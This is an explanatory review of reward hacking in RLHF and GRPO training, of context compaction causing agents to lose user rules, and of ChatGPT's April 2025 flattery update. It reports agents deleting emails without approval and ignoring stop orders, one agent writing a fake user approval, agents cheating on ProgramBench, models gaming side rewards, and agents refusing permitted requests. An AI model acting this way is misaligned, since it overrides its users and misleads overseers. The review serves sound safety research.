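Language models can show the same peak and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against a proxy reward model and graded them with a stronger "gold" one, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) recount in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As the models moved away from their starting behaviour, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell.

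### What the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty is probably the best-studied side term that developers can remove. If q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x, and p(x) is the trained model's, then the divergence is

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model shifts towards answers that the starting model almost never gave.

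The penalty discourages a model from differing from its earlier version, in order to protect the accuracy of the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) explains that it discourages the model from moving too far from the kind of answers on which the reward model was trained. Resemblance to the earlier version has no value of its own, so the experiments below judge results by the quality of the answers, not by reward minus penalty.

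There is an exact formula for the best policy under this penalty. After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to

q(x) × e^(reward / β)

where β is the penalty's weight. A small β makes the exponential steep, so even a modest error in the reward can greatly multiply the probability of a rare answer.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a case with one good answer and many rare bad ones that the proxy overrates. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and the proxy scores bad answers one point higher than the good one. The formula then gives these results.

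| Weight of the penalty, β | Share of bad answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 does little harm, which might encourage a team to lower it further, but by 0.2 most answers are bad. As the weight approaches zero, the share of bad answers approaches 100%. Testing the proxy on the starting model's answers would give little warning, since only about one in a hundred would be bad.

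The formula describes a model that has fully optimised its objective. Real training runs for a limited number of steps, and a model rarely produces answers that were very unlikely at the start, so removing the penalty may have less effect than the formula implies.

### Training with and without it

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a KL penalty, without one, and with a replacement they propose, gradient regularisation, which penalises steepness in the objective. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at a narrow peak, where a slight change in the answer would lose the high score.

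One set of experiments used a reward model to train models to follow instructions, and another AI model judged how often their answers beat reference answers. Removing the KL penalty lowered the win rate from 16.9% to 12.8% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 27.6% to 21.7% at 1.5 billion, and from 52.8% to 44.2% at 3 billion. The researchers stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training, so these figures probably leave out much of the harm that longer training would have done.

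A second set used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, to compare two ways of scoring answers. In some runs, a program checked the final answer against the correct one. In others, a small language model that also had the correct answer judged the response on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
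|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to the larger model and helped the smaller one. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than before training. In similar runs with the smaller model, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early. The smaller model filled its answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to score them too highly.

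The size of the effect is uncertain. The smaller model's figures are averages over three runs, and with the judge, the difference between training with and without the KL penalty was within the variation between runs. The paper doesn't report this variation for the larger model, so the 1.9% may partly reflect an unlucky run.

The program results fit what some developers of reasoning models have done. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained without a KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, and Kimi as a model whose developers kept the penalty for stability. Developers usually drop the penalty to let the model move further from where it started.

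Removing the penalty can be harmless here because a program that compares a final answer with the correct one applies the same test even to unusual answers. A reward model or an AI judge has to generalise from familiar answers and may misjudge unfamiliar ones. If the scoring stays accurate however much training changes the model, there is much less reason to keep the model near its starting point.

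But a program is accurate only about what it checks. The reward in these experiments also included points for formatting, and without any penalty the smaller model focused too much on those easy points, which somewhat reduced its accuracy. In another test, on harder maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty reached 15.2% on the hardest fifth of questions after 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly. The checker still marked every answer accurately, but the average score did not particularly reward improvement on the hard questions.

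### When keeping the penalty does not help

Whether a KL penalty can protect the true goal depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. As errors get larger, they become rare at least exponentially fast if their distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly if it is heavy-tailed. With heavy tails, huge errors are therefore unusual but still attainable.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives rough limits on how selective an optimiser can be before a good proxy stops helping. Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. If the errors are normally distributed, and so have light tails, the proxy stays useful until the optimiser selects roughly the top one in 50 billion options. If the tails are heavy enough, the proxy can stop being useful at the top 14%. At a correlation of 0.9, the limits are about the top 12% for normal errors and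 the top 49% for heavy-tailed ones. An ordinary validation study would find the same correlation in either case.

These results assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the case they call benign, the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error. They find that raising the proxy then keeps raising the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero.

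They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outcomes. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum. In this example, the goal falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine how quickly the harm occurs.

The KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. It does this by rarely giving extremely high-scoring answers and otherwise behaving as before.

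Two invented proxies illustrate this. Under the light-tailed proxy, an answer from the starting model scores above t with probability e^(−t), which is about 1 in 22,000 for t = 10. Under the heavy-tailed proxy, the probability is 1/t², or 1 in 100 for the same t. Suppose the model learns to score above t in a fraction 1/t of its answers and the rest don't change. Its average score then rises by about one point or more under either proxy. The KL divergence in each case is as follows.

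| Score to beat, t | Share of answers that beat it | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

With the light-tailed proxy and a penalty weight of 2, the penalty for this strategy exceeds the gain in every row. With the heavy-tailed proxy and the same weight, the penalty in the last row is only 0.012 points, while the gain is more than one. A larger weight would not fix this, because the model could use a larger t to make the divergence smaller still. If those extreme scores are pure error, the model gets a much higher reward while its answers are no better and almost all the same as before.

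Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty's weight shrinks to zero. Weakening the penalty therefore helps in this idealised case. When errors are heavy-tailed, keeping the penalty may not help. The penalty matters most when errors are moderate in size but concentrated on bad answers, as in Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, where the independence assumption fails completely.

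Real reward models seem to be closer to the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them, using each to score 30,000 random strings of text and the larger one to also score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The chatbot texts' scores looked roughly normal, and the random strings' scores gave no clear evidence of a heavy tail. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The chatbot was very unlikely to produce the best one they found, so making it do so 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence while raising the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

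This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the paper says real errors are probably not independent of quality. It also says the strategy in the table is only one of many that score well, so a training run might never find it, even with heavy tails.

A program that awards 0 or 1 for each answer avoids the problem because its errors can't exceed one point. This is another reason dropping the KL penalty can be safe in maths training. A reward based on profits would be riskier because financial returns have heavy tails.

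### Rewards that are present but outweighed

Developers now often train language models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, length and style. The training method can give one reward much more influence than its weight suggests, even if developers keep all of them.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the software adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to give the answers whose total reward was above the group's average.

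That division can cancel a weight. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1, which become −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 become the same numbers, and so would 0 and 0.1. If two answers differ only in a minor reward with a weight of 0.1, the model learns from that difference as strongly as if the weight were 1.

When GRPO scores a group of answers with several rewards, the reward that varies most within the group has the most influence on training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias as a weakness of GRPO. For example, if a proxy reward ranges from 0 to 10 across the group and an equally weighted safety reward ranges from 0 to 1, the proxy mostly determines which answers the model learns from.

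A reward that is the same for every answer in a group has no influence on training. If a model almost always behaves safely, its safety reward will be constant in most groups and so have no effect there. This is less serious than deleting the reward, because the reward matters again as soon as some answers in a group are unsafe. But if the model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, a group of eight will rarely include an unsafe answer to learn from.

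In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) showed how far this kind of imbalance can go. They trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and an equal reward for keeping the answer under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Short correct answers exist, so a model could in principle earn both rewards. The researchers measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

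A 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% of problems when trained with the correctness reward alone, but only 22.0% when the brevity reward was added. Its answers shrank to an average of nine tokens because it had learned to write down a guess without working through the problem. The smaller model's success rate fell from 48.1% to 13.8%, about what it had been before training.

In a programming version, the second reward went to programs that finished within three milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The smaller model's success rate fell from 32.5% to zero, and 98% of its programs exited almost immediately.

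They also proved that this happens in a simplified model of GRPO. One action always earns the easy reward, while another usually earns the hard one. If the sum treats the two rewards equally, the average course of training leads to the easy action from any starting point. In their example, the model starts with a 45% chance of choosing the hard action and a 5% chance of choosing the easy one. The true reward first rises as the hard action becomes more common, then falls towards 0.19 as the easy one takes over. Always choosing the hard action would earn 0.83.

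Reducing the weight did not reliably fix the problem. Li, Woo and colleagues cut the brevity reward's share to 10%, but both models still collapsed to about 20%. They also tried rewarding negative answers, which are correct for only about one problem in 20. At a 10% share, this reward did little harm to the larger model but ruined the smaller one, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

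This happens partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. On a hard problem, every answer in a group may be wrong, so only the small brevity reward sets a short answer apart. The division enlarges that difference, and the short answer is treated as a clear success whatever weight the developers gave to brevity.

Liu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to one set of competition problems by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. In a smaller model trained with equal weights on length and correctness, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness score dropped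 at first.

In these experiments the side reward overwhelmed the main one. For protective terms, the more important case is the opposite, where the main reward overwhelms the side one. Li, Woo and colleagues' proof covers this case too, because both rewards enter the sum in the same way, and the outcome depends on which is easier to earn. If holding a viewer's attention is easy and improving their wellbeing is hard, an equal sum of the two will favour attention, provided the simplified model describes the system fairly well. The language-model experiments don't test this case directly.

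### Leaving a reward out of a training stage

Leaving out a reward sometimes does less harm than these collapses. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing tests and keeping its responses short. In some training runs, they also rewarded code that ran without errors. The table shows the share of programs that failed to run on two sets of problems when the model was trained with GRPO.

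| Problems | Before training | Without the error reward | With the error reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 29.7% | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Taco | 48.9% | 37.7% | 30.0% |

Without the error reward, the model still made fewer errors than before training, because a program has to run to pass its tests. Training for the main target therefore improved the protected quality too, much as optimizing a video platform for watch time also encourages fast loading. But it produced only part of the possible improvement. On CodeContests, programs failed more than three times as often without the error reward, although the model's average test score was only slightly lower.

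Other systems depend much more on their side rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a tool-using agent whose main reward was F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the expected one. When trained on F1 alone, the agent collapsed into making many useless tool calls, and the run ended at around step 600. The other rewards helped keep training stable, so removing them hurt the F1 score too.

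For language models, a more worrying omission can occur between training stages. An early stage may teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a later one may reward only correct maths or code. The later stage then has no reward for refusing, even though the developers still want the model to refuse those requests.

A KL penalty offers some protection because it discourages the model from changing from what it was at the start of the later stage. But developers normally calculate the penalty on the questions used in that stage. If those are all maths problems, it can only indirectly limit changes in how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon, by limiting how much the model changes on maths.

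The 72.9% accuracy on GSM8K shows that a model can learn school maths without the KL penalty, but it doesn't measure whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before. To find out, researchers would need to test refusals before and after the maths training, with and without the penalty.

### Removing a term partway through

A limited search found no experiment that trains a system with a protective reward, removes the reward partway through training, and tracks what the reward protected. Two experiments come close, and in both the change seems to have been helpful or harmless.

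*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes agents that learn to defend a computer network. At first, an extra training term pushed the agent to copy a more experienced teacher. In one version, the researchers reduced this term gradually, and in another they removed it after three training intervals. Both versions matched the teacher by about episode 20, while an agent without a teacher took until about episode 110. The term was a learning aid with the same goal as the main reward, so removing it didn't free the agent to pursue anything harmful.

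The second experiment is closer to a lost penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using a KL penalty whose reference point they repeatedly reset to the current model. Each reset brought the divergence to zero, so the penalty briefly stopped pulling the model back. The reward then rose quickly until the model had moved far enough from the new reference point for the penalty to restrain it again.

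The resets usually improved the summaries' win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78.1% with resets. Two other models gained between 8 and 16 points, and a fourth lost half a point. Using a weaker penalty throughout did not produce the same improvement. In these experiments, training for longer between resets, after the reward had levelled off, moved the model to a region where its reward model was more accurate, so each new round of training started with a better proxy.

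In the earlier theory, any move away from the balance lowers the full objective. The resets don't contradict this, because the gold model scored only the summaries, not similarity to the starting model. Moving away from the old reference point could therefore raise quality as long as the reward model remained accurate. If the penalty had protected something valuable in itself, such as users' privacy, loosening it in the same way would have done direct harm that a measure of summary quality might not detect.

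## What happens when a working agent loses an instruction that limited it?

Training experiments rarely remove a protective term partway through a run, but the software around AI agents routinely removes instructions partway through tasks. Researchers can then compare the agent's behavior before and after the removal. The formula P + λS is only an analogy here, but the instruction, like a dropped term, is present at first and then lost.

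### How compaction works

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens. The user's messages, the model's replies and the output of every tool it has used, such as the text of an email, all count toward this limit, and on a long job they eventually exceed it.

The program that runs the agent, often called a scaffold, keeps count of the tokens. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Lost in Context Compaction*, compaction starts when

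length of the history ≥ α × size of the window

where α is a fraction that the developers choose. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, that happens at about 102,000 tokens. The scaffold then sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary. It discards the history, puts the summary in its place and tells the agent to continue. On a very long task this happens many times, and each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that drops out once has no way back unless somebody states it again.

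In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as the summaries that replaced them. Summaries grew little as histories got longer. One model wrote about 670 tokens to summarise 10,000 and about 860 to summarise 100,000, so it had to cover ten times as much material, including any rules, in nearly the same space. In these histories, which came from agents using tools, up to about 90% of rules survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, compared with at most 36% at 100,000.

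Limits disappear more often than goals partly because of how the summary is requested, not only because space is short. The request is typically for whatever will help the agent carry on. Anthropic's standard wording mentions the current state, next steps and things learned, but not the user's restrictions. An agent sorting emails can't continue without knowing its goal and which emails it has already read, but it can continue without knowing that it must wait for approval. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), suggests that the summarising model keeps what it needs to continue, whereas rules are needed "only to continue correctly".

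A goal also leaves traces throughout the history, such as half-finished files and lists of results, but a rule against doing something may leave none, because obeying it means not doing that thing. People also tend to state their rules at the start, far from the request for a summary at the end. With one summariser that Wang and colleagues tested, a rule in the user's first message survived 36% of the time, one in the middle 57%, and one in the last message 80%.

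### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on Yue's Mac mini, had started deleting emails without permission. According to the developer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the posts on a blog the same day, Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

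A screenshot of the chat shows the agent running commands to search for emails and trash them. One command includes a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 Yue asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 told it to stop, but it kept running commands. Yue couldn't stop the agent by phone and ran to the computer.

The explanation comes from Yue, who wrote that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the original instruction. Goldman (2026), a *Fortune* reporter, adds in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the method had worked on the test inbox for weeks. Confirming the cause would require the agent's summary, which neither Willison nor Goldman reproduces. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Goldman reports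 that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the posts Willison quotes don't report a full deletion, and the agent's own comment mentions emails to keep.

If Yue's account is right, testing on a small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox doesn't fill the context window. The lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. Perhaps the scaffold held them until the model had finished what it was doing. That would be a separate and arguably more serious fault.

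### Repeating the incident

Wang and colleagues built a similar inbox to test whether compaction could cause this. It held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and the agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. The agent had a working delete tool with no separate approval step, so only the instruction kept it from deleting emails before the user agreed.

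Compaction took place at 100,000 tokens and used the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Continue", none of which authorised a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The rule survived compaction in only 25 sessions. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among the 75 that had lost the rule.

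The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where it lost the rule, compared with 8% of those where it still had the rule. It deleted nothing in the other 47 sessions without the rule.

The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, so the 25 sessions that kept the rule came from just five summaries, which makes the sample smaller than it looks. Timing also weakens the before-and-after comparison, because an agent late in its review has more reason to start deleting than one that is still reading. The researchers couldn't run a control group that covered the whole inbox without compaction, because the inbox was too long for the model's context window.

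A second set of sessions avoids that weakness by continuing from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeating the rule in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which suggests that the missing rule caused many of the deletions.

The remaining 13 are harder to explain. In one, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and went on to delete eight emails. One possible reason is that a summary can change the goal as well as drop the limit. In a session that Wang and colleagues show in full, the task changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Repeating "don't act until I tell you to" restores the limit but doesn't correct the description of the task.

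### How many rules survive?

To measure losses more widely, Wang and colleagues created a set of tests called CONPACT. They wrote 15 rules, such as showing the user each message before sending it, using metric units, or searching the web before answering. They added each rule to the first user message of 50 long histories, which were ordinary chats, agents using tools, or long web research. They then used another model to check whether each summary of a history still contained the rule. On average, the rule survived in 17% of summaries.

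The results behind that average varied widely. Two mechanical methods, one that kept only the last five turns and one that removed less important words, preserved almost none of the rules. The open-weight models that wrote summaries preserved between 0% and 36%, depending on the prompt and the kind of history. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, preserved 98% of rules in web research but only 7% in chats, using the same prompt. That prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, so giving rules their own heading doesn't guarantee that they survive.

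The chat figures may exaggerate the problem. The researchers built each 100,000-token chat by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as expired. But each research history of that length was one continuous task, and the open-weight models still lost at least 80% of the rules. The researchers also collected 126 real instructions from software issues on GitHub, along with records of agents working on those issues. No method kept more than 29% of these instructions.

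Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on harder tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program that it can run but not read, and has to write its own version. It must not copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original. These three rules appear once, in the first message. Although the summary prompt explicitly calls for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two.

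| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Part of the rise from the first summary to the tenth probably occurs because late summaries come mostly from the two GPT models, which lose more rules. With the earliest trigger, these models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run across the study's tasks, compared with about five times for Claude Opus 4.6.

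This may not show up in an agent's results. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. They could recover most of what they needed by re-reading their own files, but those files didn't include the instruction not to use the internet.

In real coding sessions, compaction drops some kinds of instruction much more often than others. Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents and found 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary dropped 19% of them overall. It dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. With a second, stricter judging model, the overall loss was 24.5%, but the same gap between kinds appeared.

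In the recorded sessions, 81% of instructions survived, compared with an average of 17% in CONPACT. The sessions came from a different coding tool with different models, and more than a third of their instructions described the product, the kind that survives best. That mix can't fully explain the gap, because even limits on what the agent could touch survived 63% of the time. The CONPACT average also includes crude methods and small models, so 81% is probably a better guide to what users of a coding agent can expect.

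### Do agents then break the missing rules?

Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules more often when the summary had dropped them, and the answer was unclear. They looked at each ProgramBench rule after each compaction, leaving out runs in which the agent had already cheated. Agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule that was still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the recorded coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 missing instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). The rate was higher for missing instructions in both comparisons, but both differences could easily be chance.

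Compaction also can't explain most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before any compaction, usually within roughly the first 30 of about 1,400 steps. With GPT-5.4, 9 of 11 such runs first broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. But GPT-5.4's summaries dropped at least one rule 90% of the time, so many violations would follow a dropped rule even if the loss had no effect.

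Chen (2026) found a much larger effect in *Governance Decay*. Each test begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does a long stretch of ordinary work, the scaffold compacts the history, and the user then asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent takes the forbidden action. Across seven models and nine rules, agents never did so while the full rule was still in their context. After compaction, they took the forbidden action 30% of the time, compared with 47% when Chen gave them no rule.

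The models ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's figure was higher than the 37% it reached when it had never had a rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden request look like normal pending work, but with only 27 runs in each group, the gap may be noise.

One of Chen's experiments comes close to removing a term and changing nothing else. GLM-5.1 broke a rule 60% of the time when it received a summary that omitted the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. With summaries written by DeepSeek, it broke company rules in 53% of runs. GLM-5.1's perfect score in the main test therefore came from writing good summaries, not from resisting the effects of bad ones.

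The studies measure different things, but putting them side by side helps to explain why they disagree.

| Test | Broken when the rule was missing | Broken when the rule survived |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench (Salle and colleagues) | 0.6% of cases | 0.3% of cases |
| Recorded coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 29% of relevant instructions | 19% of relevant instructions |
| Inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 37% of sessions | 8% of sessions |
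| Forbidden request (Chen) | 40% of runs | 0% of runs |

How much harm a lost rule does seems to depend heavily on how often the task calls for what the rule forbade. Chen's agents had to choose whether to take the forbidden action, because the user asked them for it directly. (The 40% comes from a subset of 81 runs for which three models judged whether the rule had survived.) The inbox agent's task led naturally towards deletion, but the agent still usually held back. A ProgramBench agent could go many steps without any reason to use the internet.

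Chen's figures probably also reflect harsher compaction than many agents face, because the tests used a deliberately tight word limit. When Chen varied the limit, the share of rules that survived in summaries fell from 88% at 300 words to 23% at 15 words, and the share that agents broke rose from 7% to 28%.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

One remedy is to keep the rules out of the history that the model rewrites. In this method, which Chen calls pinning, the scaffold stores the rule separately and adds it back, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and used about 47 tokens each time. Agents with a pinned rule still carried out 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. Agents with the rule in its original place and no compaction carried out only 90%, because they sometimes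 refused requests that the rule allowed.

Some scaffolds already protect the system message, the part of the history that developers use for standing instructions. When Chen put the rules there, compaction didn't increase violations. It increased them by 50 points when the same rules came from the user, and by 45 points when they came from the agent's stored memory. A rule that a user types into the chat doesn't get this protection unless the scaffold recognises it and moves it to the system message.

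Wang and colleagues built a tool that uses a small language model to check each user message, as it arrives, for instructions meant to last. The tool adds these to a list, which the scaffold places after the summary at each compaction. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules in CONPACT. By comparison, adding a one-sentence request for every lasting rule to the summary prompt raised survival in chats from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

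Compliance rose as well, from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test offered two answers, and a model with no rule chose the right one about half the time, so 54% is close to what a model would score without the rule. In a test on six of the rules, where the model wrote its own replies and could use tools, it followed a rule 32% of the time after ordinary compaction and almost always when the rule came straight after the summary. With the full history and no compaction, it followed a rule 73% of the time. Part of the benefit of pinning may therefore come from moving an old rule close to the current request, where the model is more likely to follow it.

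The tool worked least well on limits on actions, such as a ban on sending messages, which are the rules that matter most for safety. It caught 88% of them, compared with 97% of preferences. It also only adds rules to its list. If a user first tells the agent to wait for approval and later lets it act freely, the old rule stays on the list, and the agent has to work out from the rest of the text that it no longer applies. Pinning also requires that somebody be able to state the rule in a sentence, so it can't protect a limit that the user conveyed only through a series of corrections.

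### Drifting with every objective in view

A model can also neglect part of its objective when nobody has removed anything. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with four simple text simulations. In one, the model harvests a resource that regrows. In two others, it keeps one or two quantities near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. In the last, it divides up to ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns.

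The paper tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and its February 2026 revision added no other models. Each model played every simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, its context included the rules, the complete history and a separate score for each objective, so nothing was missing.

In some trials the models did well throughout. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then failed in recognisable ways. Some pushed a quantity far past its target, sometimes by increasing amounts, and some focused on one objective and neglected the other. In the harvesting simulation, GPT-4o mini often started well by letting the resource grow to its maximum, but then harvested too little and fell into a repetitive cycle.

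The scoring gave the models no reason to do this. In the last simulation, the two goals start with totals of 110 and 120, and letting them drift apart incurs a penalty. By the simulation's formulas, a model that put all ten units into the second goal at every step would gain about 4.7 points on the tenth step and lose about 50 to the penalty. A model that first evened out the totals and then split its units equally would gain about 6.2 points on that step and incur no penalty.

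Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the most likely cause is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its own earlier actions instead of responding to their results. They suggest that even the runaway growth may be a form of this. They also point to the models' difficulty with waiting. When regulating one quantity, the models could wait while it drifted back towards its target, but when regulating two they often couldn't, even though the two were independent. They reject the idea that the models simply became incoherent, because the failures followed regular patterns and began long before the context window was full.

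If self-imitation is the cause, these models only looked like optimisers that had lost a term. An optimiser of P alone would raise P, but a model that pushes a quantity past its target lowers it. Pinning the rules wouldn't have helped, since the models already saw them at every step. Both models are small and date from 2024, so researchers would need to repeat the tests to find out whether current models drift in the same way.

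### How far does the analogy hold?

An optimiser that loses S raises P until something stops it, but an agent that loses a rule still has a task, and most tasks end. If an agent is asked to reply to ten emails and sends the replies without showing its user the drafts, it breaks the rule ten times but has no reason to send an eleventh reply. This makes the extreme outcomes in Russell's warning less likely for such an agent.

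In the Zhuang–Hadfield-Menell model, a system that loses a term ends up where it would have gone if it had never had that term. Chen's agents moved in the same direction when they lost a rule, from 0% violations towards the 47% rate among agents that never received one. But an optimiser ends up at an extreme, whereas an agent falls back on how the model normally handles such a request. In slightly more than half of Chen's runs with no rule, the agent didn't take the forbidden action.

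The analogy is closer when a task has no natural end. One of the comments in Yue's screenshot was "Keep looping until we clear everything old", which describes a quantity to push as far as it will go. The earlier mathematics gave a slow start because it assumed small steps away from a balance, but an agent that has lost the rule about approval can do damage at once by deleting an email in its next action.

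Compaction changes only the text a model sees, so the default behavior it learned in training remains. Five of Chen's nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. Compaction raised violations of these by an average of 50 percentage points. The other four rules prohibited things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or deleting a production database. Violations of those rose by only 6 points because the written rules were largely redundant.

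Training can't replace written rules, though. No developer can train a model on every company's spending limit or every user's wish to approve deletions, and later training can weaken the limits it learned. The problem is also easy to miss, because trained limits can remain after written rules are lost. A safety team that tested Chen's agents only by asking for a social security number would have found no change after compaction, even though violations of the ban on emailing outsiders rose by 62 points.

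## What has happened in live products and institutions?

Researchers who study compaction can put a missing rule back into a summary and run the same task again. Companies and governments rarely run such a test when they change what they reward, so evidence from live systems depends on whatever comparison is available. The data from two AI products, ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed, are fairly weak. The best measurements come from schemes for paying doctors, who are not AI systems but do respond to a formula that adds up several targets.

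### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they edited the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

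The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and altering how the model used memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. That signal was still present, but other influences outweighed it, much as one training reward can overwhelm another in experiments.

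Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an invented example shows how several can combine to favour flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three.

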